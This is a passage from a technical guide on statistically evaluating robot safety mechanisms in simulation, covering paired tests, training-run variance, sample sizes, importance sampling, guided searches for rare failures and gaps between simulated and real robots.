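| **No collision with mechanism off** | 878 | 2 |
| **Collision with mechanism off** | 113 | 7 |

In 885 rooms the outcome was the same under both settings, so these rooms don't help to decide which setting is safer. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the other 115 rooms, which split 113 to 2. If the mechanism had no effect on safety, each of these rooms would be equally likely to fall into either group. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 113 to 2 would then be less than 1 in 10³⁰.

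The tester also needs the size of the effect. The collision rate fell by (113 − 2) ÷ 1,000, or 11.1 percentage points. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n, where *b* = 113, *c* = 2 and *n* = 1,000. This is about one percentage point, so the 95% interval is about 9.1 to 13.1 points.

Pairing hardly matters for this comparison, since two separate sets of 1,000 rooms would have given almost the same interval. It matters more when two mechanisms fail in mostly the same rooms. Suppose mechanism A collides in 9 rooms and mechanism B in 15, including 8 rooms where both collide. Their outcomes differ in 8 other rooms, and A does better in 7 of them. Equally good mechanisms would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. If the same totals came from separate sets of rooms, equally good mechanisms would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time.

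Of the 880 rooms that were safe without the mechanism, 2 ended in a collision with it on. That is about 0.2%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.8%. The net reduction of 111 collisions hides these 2 rooms, but they deserve inspection. The mechanism may have refused a turn that would have saved the robot, or the fallback action may have driven it into a pillar. The collisions could also be bad luck, so the tester should repeat both rooms with new chance events, with and without the mechanism.

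### What counts as one trial

All these formulas assume independent trials. The robot proposed 50,000 actions in the 1,000 rooms, but consecutive actions in a room have nearly the same surroundings and come from the same policy. Gao and colleagues therefore count an episode of 1,000 steps as one trial. The robot can also repeat a blocked attempt, so an interval for the missed-danger rate of 9 in 500 is too narrow if it treats the 500 dangerous actions as separate trials.

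Several episodes in one room are also related, because a room with an awkward doorway is awkward every time. The correlation ρ between the outcomes of two episodes in the same room measures how strongly. It is 0 if all rooms are equally dangerous, and 1 if each room ends in a collision either always or never. For *n* rooms with *m* episodes each, the equivalent number of independent episodes is

n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

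With 1,000 rooms, 10 episodes per room and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 1,800. Running 100 episodes per room raises it only to about 1,980, and more episodes can never raise it above 2,000. If the tester can run 10,000 episodes and generating rooms takes little compute, it is better to estimate the catastrophe rate from 10,000 rooms with one episode each.

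### Another training run can give another result

Testing one trained policy in 10,000 rooms does not show how the next training run will turn out. This matters if the claim concerns a training method or if the team will retrain the blocker for each new robot, but not if the team will install exactly the policy and blocker it tested.

Training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, in which only the random seed differed. Splitting the runs into two groups of five and averaging each group gave learning curves that differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If the two groups had been labeled as different methods, this difference could have been reported as evidence that one method was better.

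The zero-failure bound is an upper bound on the chance that the next training run is bad, given that no run so far has been. Suppose a run counts as bad if its catastrophe rate exceeds 2%. After one good run, the bound is 95%. After five it is 45%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 good runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 runs per method. Even when all 50 succeed, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run succeeds starts at 92.9%.

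Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight methods 20 times on each of eight simulated tasks in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, to see how uncertainty in the results shrinks with more runs. Half the width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the average score or cost with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it only slowly. On the hardest tasks it was still around 30% with ten runs. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three runs is poor evidence that training is stable.

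More test episodes do not replace more training runs. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) separated variation between runs from variation between episodes in five simulated control tasks. With ten runs, evaluating each on 100 episodes instead of ten would have helped only slightly. But the study measured average reward. If a catastrophe happens in 1% of rooms, a run's ten test episodes would usually include none, so a safety test needs many rooms as well as several runs.

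### Resampling both runs and rooms

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of agents that carry out multi-step tasks, resamples training runs first and then test items within each run. According to the paper, comparisons based on items alone underestimate the uncertainty, because all outcomes within a run come from the same trained network.

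Its procedure draws a separate list of items for each run. When every run crosses the same rooms, the tester should draw one list of rooms and use it for all of them, because a difficult room may be difficult for every trained policy. Separate lists would partly average this effect away and make the interval too narrow. The adapted procedure is:

1. Make a table with one row per training run and one column per room. Each cell holds the outcomes with the mechanism on and off, including all repeated episodes in that room.
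2. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw as many columns as the table has, also with replacement, and use these rooms for every run drawn in step 2.
4. Calculate the catastrophe rates with the mechanism on and off, and the difference between them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times. For each quantity, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

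Suppose five training runs have 4, 6, 7, 9 and 54 collisions in the same 1,000 rooms. The average rate is 1.6%. If the tester treats the results as 5,000 independent episodes, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 2.0%, but four of the runs have rates below it and the fifth has a rate well above it. Resampling both runs and rooms gives an interval of roughly 0.4% to 4%. This interval is wide because one run in five went badly and the tester doesn't know how often that happens. The report should therefore list the rate for each run as well as the average.

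With few runs, even this interval is only approximate. *How Much, Then Where*, which had three runs per method, warns about this. The bootstrap also fails when the table contains no catastrophes, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. In that case, the tester can apply the zero-failure bound to each trained policy and, separately, to the number of runs, as above.

### Choosing the numbers in advance

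For a comparison, the tester first chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and then calculates how many trials are needed to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Statisticians call this chance the *power* of the test. For two rates p₁ and p₂ measured in separate rooms, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Gao and colleagues give about 356 trials per policy for telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart, and this formula gives 353. Showing that a mechanism lowers the collision rate from 12% to 0.9% takes only about 75 rooms per setting. Telling apart two mechanisms with collision rates of 0.9% and 1.8% takes about 2,600 rooms per setting, because the difference is much smaller. Testing both mechanisms in the same rooms can reduce this number if they tend to fail in the same ones.

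The number of training runs must be calculated separately, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to do this for deep reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from *post-training*, the further training of an existing model, where scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Detecting a gain of five points took 16 runs per method, three points took 44, and two points took 99. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Robots' scores will have a different standard deviation, so the tester should estimate it from a few pilot runs.

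To test against a fixed limit, testers have to decide how many collisions to allow. Suppose the robot may collide in at most 1 room in 1,000. A test of 3,000 rooms with no collisions would support that limit, but a good mechanism can easily fail such a test because of one unlucky collision. The table shows larger tests that allow some collisions and still support the limit with 95% confidence.

| Collisions allowed | Rooms needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 4,000 |
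|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 87% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 95% |

A mechanism four times as safe as required fails the shortest test more often than it passes. If simulation takes little compute, one of the longer tests is worth the extra time. The tester has to choose a row of the table before the test starts, because moving down a row after each collision gives the mechanism several chances to pass.

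### Stopping early

Repeating a test until it passes causes a similar problem. Suppose the true collision rate is 0.3% per room, so a test of 1,000 rooms has a 5% chance of showing no collisions. A team that runs up to five such tests and reports the first one without a collision has a 23% chance of finding one to report.

Adding trials to an inconclusive comparison is also an error. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, call this *p-hacking*, or adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. In their simulations, repeating an ordinary test after every new trial raised the false alarm rate above the 5% limit.

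Their alternative is a *sequential test* called STEP, which lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among all the points at which the test could stop. For each point, a program calculates how likely every combination of successes would be if the two policies were equally good. The test stops only at combinations unlikely enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm within 5%.

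In one comparison, two robot policies folded a towel successfully in 56% and 92% of trials, and STEP reached a decision after 19 trials per policy, out of a maximum of 50. In a simulated cube-stacking task, the success rates were 0% and 3%, which is closer to the rates in a safety test. STEP needed 225 trials per policy there, while two other valid sequential methods needed 329 and 417. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, none of the methods reached a decision within 100 trials. STEP assumes the two policies' outcomes are independent, so a tester who runs both in the same rooms should look for a sequential test designed for paired results.

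*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests also save trials when each episode gets a graded score instead of a success or failure. A safety test could score each episode by the smallest distance to an obstacle. But only two of the methods the paper compared remained valid without assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

Comparing many mechanisms raises the chance of a false alarm. Five mechanisms make ten pairs, so the simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, allows each pair only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. *AnyRank* (2026) calls this inefficient and reallocates the allowed chance of a false alarm between comparisons as the test proceeds.

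This effort is mainly worthwhile when trials take a lot of time or money, as on a physical robot or in a slow simulator. If testing in 30,000 rooms takes two hours, it is simpler to fix the number of rooms in advance and look at the results once.

### Tuning on the test rooms

A team that adjusts the blocker's threshold on the test rooms gradually fits the blocker to those rooms. If the team keeps lowering the threshold until none of the 1,000 rooms ends in a collision, the zero-failure bound no longer applies, because it stopped only when the count was zero.

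Choosing the best of several versions has the same effect. Suppose a team trains 20 blockers, each with a true collision rate of 0.9%, and tests each one in its own 1,000 rooms. The best will typically have about four collisions, so the team would report a rate of 0.4%, less than half the true rate. If all 20 blockers cross the same rooms, their results are more alike and the error is smaller, but the reported rate still tends to be too low.

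The team should therefore use its separate development rooms to choose both the version and the threshold. Stopping training as soon as the test result looks good is also tuning. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this problem. A team can fix the length of training beforehand and test once, or test on fresh environments after each round of training, with a stopping rule that accounts for all the earlier tests. The second method guarantees the quality of the final network only if further training doesn't make it worse.

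### Guarantees with a confidence and a failure probability

Some studies give *probably approximately correct* guarantees, which take the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most ε". Here ε is an upper limit on the chance that the next room ends in catastrophe, and δ is the chance that the test drew unusually easy rooms and set that limit too low. In the simplest case, the zero-failure bound, 1,000 rooms without a failure give ε = 0.3% at δ = 5% and ε = 0.69% at δ = 0.1%. For the same ε, raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes about 2.3 times as many rooms, while cutting ε to a tenth at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

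Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a more general version. They train a policy, record 1,000 of its trajectories (the sequences of states in its episodes) and mark each as safe or unsafe. They then fit a strict and a lenient boundary around the states they consider safe. Safety is least certain for the states between the two boundaries, so they train the policy further from starting points likely to lead there.

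The guarantee rests on a theorem from control theory. If someone fits *d* parameters to N sampled scenarios and *k* of the scenarios still violate the requirement, the theorem allows any ε for which

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ

The sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With no violations and one parameter, the formula reduces to the earlier zero-failure bound, (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. Each additional parameter weakens the guarantee because the fit can adapt more closely to the particular scenarios. For 1,000 scenarios without a violation and δ = 5%, ε is 0.3% with one parameter, about 0.5% with two and about 1.6% with ten.

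The theorem covers only convex problems, in which any setting between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. In principle, it could help a team that lowered a single threshold until its test rooms were free of collisions. But the problem isn't convex if lowering the threshold can cause a new collision, as the mechanism may have done in the 2 rooms above. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem either, so the formula can't account for a blocker's weights.

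With δ = 0.1%, Prashant and Easwaran report bounds on the probability of a violation before and after the further training. For a simulated four-legged robot, the range narrowed from 11%–41% to 9%–18%. For a cart balancing a pole, it narrowed from 21%–48% to 10%–15%. The narrower ranges are more informative, but one violation in every ten episodes would be far too many for most physical robots.

The figures also need some caution because they come from a shortcut formula rather than the theorem. For one parameter and no violations, the shortcut allows ε = 0 after any number of trajectories, although no finite test can support that value. Anyone who adopts the method should solve the theorem's inequality numerically.

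Every bound in this section depends on independent draws from one fixed distribution. Prashant and Easwaran call it a "trivial assumption" that the sampled trajectories represent those in deployment, but it is hard to satisfy. It fails if the tester replaces rooms that look unfair, if the generator changes halfway through, or if the policy keeps learning during the test. It also fails if the robot later works in a building with a different mix of rooms. Suppose 1,000 rooms, 70 of them with narrow doorways, produce no collisions. The upper bound is 0.3% for the generator's mix. For a building in which every doorway is narrow, only the 70 rooms count, and the bound is 4.2%.

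## Finding rare failures that random sampling misses

Random testing can miss a catastrophic failure even when the test runs longer than training did. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After just under 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 300,000 random episodes would show no falls 6.5% of the time, and a more practical test of 10,000 would show none 91% of the time.

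After 10,000 clean episodes, the zero-failure bound correctly rules out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000, but the tester still learns nothing about what makes the humanoid fall. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this combination of rare dangerous events and many variables that might cause them the "curse of rarity".

### Oversampling the dangerous rooms

Suppose 1% of a generator's rooms have a narrow gap, and the robot collides in 5% of those and nowhere else. Its collision rate over all rooms is then 0.05%. A test of 1,000 random rooms includes about ten with a narrow gap and has a 61% chance of ending without a collision.

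If the tester draws half of the 1,000 rooms from those with narrow gaps, the robot collides about 25 times. The raw rate of 2.5% is fifty times too high, so each room needs a weight, which is its share in the generator divided by its share in the test. The weight is 1% ÷ 50% = 0.02 for a room with a narrow gap and 99% ÷ 50% = 1.98 for any other room. The weighted rate is

25 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05%

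This method is called *importance sampling*, and the stratified test described earlier is a simple form of it. In general, the weights can differ from room to room:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = P(xᵢ) ÷ Q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if room xᵢ ended in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, P is the probability that the generator produces the room, and Q is the probability that the test uses it. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, as long as Q is above zero for every room where a catastrophe can happen. If the tester had left out the ordinary rooms, no weight could have accounted for collisions in them.

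A random test would need about 50,000 rooms to produce 25 collisions. The weighted test needs far fewer, but it provides less information about ordinary rooms because it includes only 500 of them. The zero-failure bound for ordinary rooms is therefore 0.6%, twelve times the estimated overall rate. One collision in an ordinary room would raise the overall estimate from 0.05% to 0.25%, because it would add 1.98 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.2 percentage points. If simulation takes little compute, the tester should add several thousand ordinary rooms and recalculate the weights.

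### Learning from weaker agents where to look

In this example, the tester already knows that narrow gaps are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues wanted to find the dangerous conditions automatically, but the finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples. Agents fail much more often earlier in training, so the researchers learned from those failures:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random exploration the agent was using, and whether it failed.
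2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure f(x) from a starting condition *x* and the other recorded information. Leave out the beginning of training, when the agent fails at almost everything.
3. To find a failure, draw thousands of starting conditions from the generator and run the finished agent only on the one with the highest prediction. Repeat with new draws until it fails.
4. To estimate the failure rate, draw conditions from the generator, keep each with probability √f(x), and run the agent on those kept. Count each failure as 1/√f(x), average over all runs, and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large sample from the generator.

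The division in step 4 cancels the oversampling. The square root gives the least variable estimate when the outcome in each condition is partly random and the predictions are correct. If one condition leads to failure 64% of the time and another 1%, the test should use the first condition eight times as often as the second, not 64 times.

The network only needs to learn which conditions are more dangerous than others, and a weak agent can provide many examples of that. If the predictions are all ten times too high, the ranking in step 3 stays the same, and the factor cancels out in step 4.

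The researchers tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. For the car, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and the catastrophe was hitting a wall.

| | Random test | Guided test |
|---|---|---|
| Car: episodes to the first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes to the first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
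| Humanoid: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median over five agents. The last two rows give the number of episodes after which 95% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate. For the humanoid, random sampling took an expected 77 hours of simulation to find a fall. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

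Random testing was also poor at choosing between versions of the humanoid saved during training. Reliability did not improve steadily, so the last version wasn't necessarily the safest. After about 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 versions had never fallen, so the tester couldn't rank those 36. The guided test selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one the random test selected.

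### When the finished agent fails in new ways

The method fails if the finished agent's failures don't resemble those of its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting poses that had caused falls in training. This usually found a fall after about 10,000 episodes, but it failed for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle all those poses and still fell from others. The predictor could find that agent's falls because it had learned which kinds of pose were dangerous.

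Individual failures logged during training can quickly go out of date. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran configurations from the training logs of three simulated tasks with the finished agents. In a parking task, the outcome changed in only 2% of configurations, but about 60% of the logged failures became successes. In a humanoid task, more than half of the finished agent's failures occurred in configurations where the agent had succeeded during training. Some of these changes may be due to random exploration during training. Predictors trained on the old logs still ranked configurations by the finished agent's risk of failure much better than chance, so the general pattern of failures had carried over.

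A bad predictor harms rate estimates more than searches, because a search needs only one failure while an estimate has to cover every kind. If the predictor gives a dangerous condition a score close to zero, the test rarely includes that condition. The estimate is then usually too low, but occasionally far too high, when the condition does turn up and gets a large weight. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against 5 million random episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Testers who can't run that many can run a random and a guided test side by side, as the paper suggests, and use the random estimate if it includes several failures and the guided one otherwise. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

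### Searching for different failures

A search is useful because it produces a set of environments that someone can inspect, so later methods try to find more failures with fewer simulator runs, and to find different kinds of failure. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, modified configurations step by step to raise their predicted chance of failure. This found 50% more failures than drawing many random configurations and picking the one with the highest predicted chance.

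DreamTest predicts how an episode will unfold, not just its outcome. A network trained on the agent's log simulates the agent's next action, what the agent will observe and whether the episode ends, and repeats this several times for each configuration. The real simulator then runs only the 50 most promising tests. On average, DreamTest's best version found more new failures than the best rival predictor on each task: 14.5 against 11.2 in parking, 21.5 against 17.6 with the humanoid, and 12.2 against 6.8 with a small self-driving car. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. The self-driving car went off the track in 12.8% of the rerun configurations. If these are typical of the generator, random testing would find about six failures in 50 tracks, only slightly fewer than the best rival found.

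Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new only if its configuration was not already logged as a failure, because searches that start from logged failures can return to them. A slightly shifted copy of a logged failure still counts as new under this rule, so they also grouped the failing episodes by behaviour. DreamTest covered the most groups for almost every number of groups they tried. Grouping failures by behaviour is worth copying, since 20 failures at the same narrow gap should count as one finding.

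In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for object positions, camera angles, lighting and colours that made robot arms fail at simple tasks. A search that only maximised failures, with no reward for variety, kept returning to a few similar configurations. Their method, Q-DEG, also rewards environments that produce different activity in the policy's network at the start of the task. One policy, π0.5, succeeded in 98.4% of the standard tasks but only 38.0% of the environments Q-DEG found for it.

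Q-DEG ignores environments in which all four attempts fail, because it is meant to collect successful attempts for further training. A safety test shouldn't use this rule. If the robot fails 90% of its attempts in some room, the rule would discard that room 66% of the time.

### Why a search result is not a failure rate

In the parking task, at least 29% of DreamTest's 50 tests ended in failure, compared with 1.4% of the rerun configurations. The first figure mainly measures how good the search is, since a better search would raise it without any change in the agent. Similarly, π0.5's 62% failure rate in the searched environments doesn't show how often it would fail in an ordinary kitchen.

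A tester can weight the results of such a test to estimate the failure rate only if they know the probability of drawing each environment. This probability is hard to calculate when an algorithm picks the environment with the highest of 10,000 predictions. It is also hard to calculate when a method repairs environments after drawing them, because many different drafts can become the same repaired room. A tester who wants a rate should therefore use a sampling rule with known probabilities from the beginning, like the one in step 4.

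*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground. At each step, a network scored 10,000 possible bumps and dips by how likely they were to cause a failure, and the test chose high-scoring ones more often. Each episode's weight was the product of its steps' weights. With about 120,000 episodes per system, the estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for an improved system. A random test of the same size would have produced only about 43 failures of the original policy. In the weighted test, 681 episodes failed only with the original policy and 335 failed only with the improved system.

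Like a safety mechanism with a learned fallback, the improved system switches to a second policy, trained on difficult cases, when the predicted risk is high. But the network that predicts the risk is also used to select the test terrain. If it underestimates the risk of a certain kind of bump, the original policy stays in control there, and the test rarely includes that bump. When the test favours high-scoring terrain, it still draws 1% of the terrain evenly, which keeps the estimate unbiased, but such a bump can get as little as a hundredth of its normal share. A tester should train a separate predictor for the test, ideally on different data.

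He and colleagues also used weights in 50 trials with a real robot arm that placed a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). They report an *effective sample size* of 12.4, calculated as (Σwᵢ)² ÷ Σwᵢ², so the weights were about as uneven as if only 12 of the 50 trials had counted. The formula doesn't account for where the failures happen. It gives 510 for the invented test with 500 narrow-gap rooms, although that test measures the collision rate far better than 1,000 random rooms would. A low value is a reason to check the individual weights, but the interval is the better guide to precision.

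A failure can also require two rare events at once. If 1% of rooms have a narrow gap and the robot skids on 1% of its passes through one, only one room in 10,000 has both. Choosing rooms with narrow gaps doesn't make the skid more likely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), also adjusts the chance events during the episode, depending on the system's current state. Its estimates were more accurate than those of standard methods on four simulated systems. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, by Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), uses a generative network to sample the environment and the course of the episode together, and proves that this finds failures more often than sampling one after the other.

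### Training on the failures

Hard environments can also be used for training. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) identifies features common to a navigation policy's failures, generates environments with those features and trains the policy on successful attempts in them. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with π0.5, whose success rate in held-out environments from the Q-DEG search rose from 38.0% to 81.8%.

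Part of this gain is probably a selection effect. The search picked those environments because the original version failed in them, so almost any other version would look better there. A version trained on environments with random changes reached 61.8%. Success on the standard tasks fell slightly, from 98.4% to 95.6%.

Training on difficult cases can also make a policy worse overall. In two simulated tests of robot arms by He and colleagues, the policies trained this way failed more often than the originals (2.13% against 1.87%, and 16.3% against 14.4%). Systems that used the new policies only when the predicted risk was high, and the originals otherwise, failed less often than the originals alone (1.40% and 13.3%).

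Environments found by a search are no longer held out once a team has trained on them. The team then needs a new search to find the remaining weaknesses and a new random or weighted test to measure the failure rate.

### Searching against a safety mechanism

Most of these studies tested policies without a separate safety mechanism, though *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) included a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. A working mechanism makes failures rarer, so a predictor has even fewer failures to learn from. Learning from weaker versions should also work for safety mechanisms. A tester could train several blockers on a tenth of the data, or raise the threshold at which they intervene, and record where the robot collides. This again assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar places.

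Uesato and colleagues explain that some classical search methods would not work well on their tasks because the only signal was whether the agent failed. The near-miss measure described earlier, the smallest distance to an obstacle, gives such methods a value to reduce step by step. But that distance may be the same in every room if the mechanism always stops the robot 10 centimetres from an obstacle.

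A more useful measure is how much distance the mechanism leaves beyond what the robot needs to stop. Suppose a robot needs 0.5 metres to stop. In one room, the mechanism first intervenes 0.7 metres from a pillar, leaving a margin of 0.2 metres. In another, a door frame partly hides the pillar, and the mechanism intervenes at 0.55 metres, leaving only 0.05 metres. The robot avoids a collision in both rooms, but the second is closer to a failure. The search can then shift the door frame until the margin disappears or stops shrinking.

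The search should also target states in which the mechanism has no safe fallback. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes shields that change a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. This works only if some available action satisfies the condition. The review calls it a core issue that there may be no such action and that robots can get stuck near the edge of the permitted region. Designers can relax the condition so that the shield always finds an action, but the robot may then violate the limit and incur a penalty.

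A tester can find these states by logging every step at which the mechanism rejected all actions or had to choose the least risky one. If an earlier state in the episode still had a safe way out, the mechanism failed to detect a danger. Otherwise, the room is invalid. Biagiola and Tonella describe an approach by Tappler and colleagues that searches for states just before a catastrophe from which a safe continuation still exists, and brings the agent there as a test.

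Environments with moving objects need a separate search for cases where standing still is unsafe. A robot that stops for an approaching cart is safe in a wide room but not in a corridor as narrow as the cart. The search therefore has to control the carts' routes as well as the walls. The search is also worth repeating with the danger-seeking policy described earlier.

### Simulator bugs and empty searches

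A search can also find failures caused by faults in the simulator. Suppose that in one room in 10,000, two obstacles overlap and the simulator throws the robot into a wall. A random test of 1,000 rooms has about a 10% chance of including such a room. A search that scores 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one, and if the predictor has learned that these rooms end in collisions, the search will pick it.

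Designers can prevent some false failures by excluding impossible or invalid scenes. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from another agent's successful episodes, so that standing was possible from every pose. Biagiola and Tonella only allowed configurations that met fixed rules, such as no parked car in the target space. Q-DEG moves misplaced objects as little as possible until the scene fits the instruction again. The tester should still watch a recording of every failure and repeat it with smaller simulation time steps or in a second simulator. A failure that disappears when repeated may be a simulator bug, but the tester should record it rather than delete it.

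A predicted failure needs a real run to confirm it. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edited camera images to predict how twelve changes, such as a different table height, would affect two robot policies. In more than 500 experiments with real robots, the predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predictions are accurate enough to decide which changes to test first, but their errors are far too large for measuring a catastrophe rate of 0.9%.

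The most serious objection is that a search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Fifty searched rooms without a collision don't support any upper bound on the collision rate, because the search didn't draw them at random from the generator. The robot may be safe, or the predictor may have learned the wrong pattern. One way to tell is to plant a fault, such as making the blocker ignore obstacles below knee height in rooms with a narrow gap, and run the same search again. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find a real one is very weak evidence of safety. If it finds the planted fault, the evidence is stronger, but only that the robot has no similar weaknesses.

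## What the results say about a real robot

A catastrophe rate from held-out rooms describes one generator, one simulator and one definition of catastrophe. It holds for a physical robot only if five things match: the mix of rooms, the way the robot responds to commands, what its sensors report, how quickly its commands take effect, and what counts as harm. Otherwise the simulated and the real rate can agree only by luck. Written as a sum over kinds of room, the rate is

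catastrophe rate = Σ (share of rooms of this kind) × (catastrophe rate in rooms of this kind)

The share of each kind of room depends on the generator in testing and on the building in reality. The rate within each kind of room depends on the other four conditions.

### The same robot in another building

The robot in the narrow-gap example collides in 5% of rooms with a narrow gap and nowhere else. Only 1% of the generator's rooms have such a gap, so its overall collision rate is 0.05%. If 20% of the rooms in a real building have one, the rate is 1%, twenty times as high, with the robot and the physics unchanged. Testing in more generated rooms would only make the 0.05% estimate more precise.

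A wrong mix of rooms is the easiest mismatch to correct because the tester can count the real rooms. If a survey of 50 randomly chosen rooms finds ten with a narrow gap, the 95% interval for their share is 10% to 34%. The overall collision rate is then between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or somewhat wider because the 5% collision rate in narrow-gap rooms is also an estimate. The survey should count crossings rather than rooms, since a delivery robot may use one awkward doorway forty times a day and never enter most of the building.

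This correction assumes that the robot collides in 5% of physical rooms with a narrow gap, but the other mismatches can change that figure.

### How a working mechanism can fail on hardware

The robot in the earlier braking example drives at 1 metre per second and needs 0.5 metres to stop. Suppose its safety mechanism starts braking 0.6 metres from an obstacle, which leaves a margin of 10 centimetres.

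This mechanism can fail at a glass door. A laser distance sensor may miss the door because most of the light passes through the glass, and measure the distance to the wall three metres behind it instead. The mechanism then doesn't intervene before the robot hits the door at full speed. A generator that adds distance errors of up to 5 centimetres won't produce this three-metre error. The tester can look for such cases by recording the real sensor in front of the building's own doors, at several angles and in different light, and running the mechanism on the recordings.

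Converting a real robot's sensor data to the simulation's format doesn't correct sensor errors. *FAITH* (2026) put a learned safety mechanism on a humanoid robot and reduced each laser scan to the nearest point in each of 64 directions, as in the simulation. Any point the laser missed would still be missing from the reduced scan. The paper acknowledges that its hardware demonstrations include no safety statistics and don't quantify the effects of laser noise or delays.

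On a wet floor, the same robot might brake only half as hard and need a full metre to stop. The mechanism detects a pillar and starts braking 0.6 metres away, as designed, but the robot still hits the pillar at about 0.63 metres per second. The log would show no missed danger, because braking at 0.6 metres is early enough on the simulated floor.

A late command has a similar effect. At 1 metre per second, a robot covers the whole 10-centimetre margin during a delay of 0.1 seconds. Many simulators pause while the policy and the mechanism compute, so there is no delay unless the tester adds one. Gao and colleagues point out that a real robot and its surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation. The humanoid in *FAITH* receives ten laser scans per second and reuses each one until the next arrives, so a scan can be 0.1 seconds old when the mechanism starts its calculation.

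Mechanisms that simulate the future can be slower still. *Shield-Loco* (2026) plans a four-legged robot's footsteps three times per second, while the walking policy underneath runs 50 times per second. Between two plans, a person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers 40 centimetres. In *Layered Safety* (2026), a predictive mechanism on the same model of robot failed all ten trials with a moving obstacle, which the paper attributes to the mechanism's low control rate. Combining it with a faster mechanism gave the highest success rate in every experiment. Testers can check for this problem in advance by measuring the delays on the robot, including the rare long ones, and adding them to the simulator.

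The fallback action can also be dangerous in ways the simulator doesn't count. A robot that stops on a flat simulated floor is safe, but a real one may roll backwards on a ramp, fall over if it freezes in mid-step, or block a doorway that people need in an emergency. None of these involves driving into an obstacle, so the simulator may record an acceptable timeout. The diabetes study described earlier had the same kind of problem, because its shield's fallback doses were harmful. The fallback is worth testing alone on hardware, from every situation in which the mechanism might trigger it.

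People are harder to simulate than carts because they react to the robot. A person and a robot may both move aside in the same direction, repeatedly blocking each other. Once people learn that the robot always stops, some will cut in front of it more closely. The mechanism then changes the mix of situations it faces, and a test with fixed routes can't sample that mix in advance.

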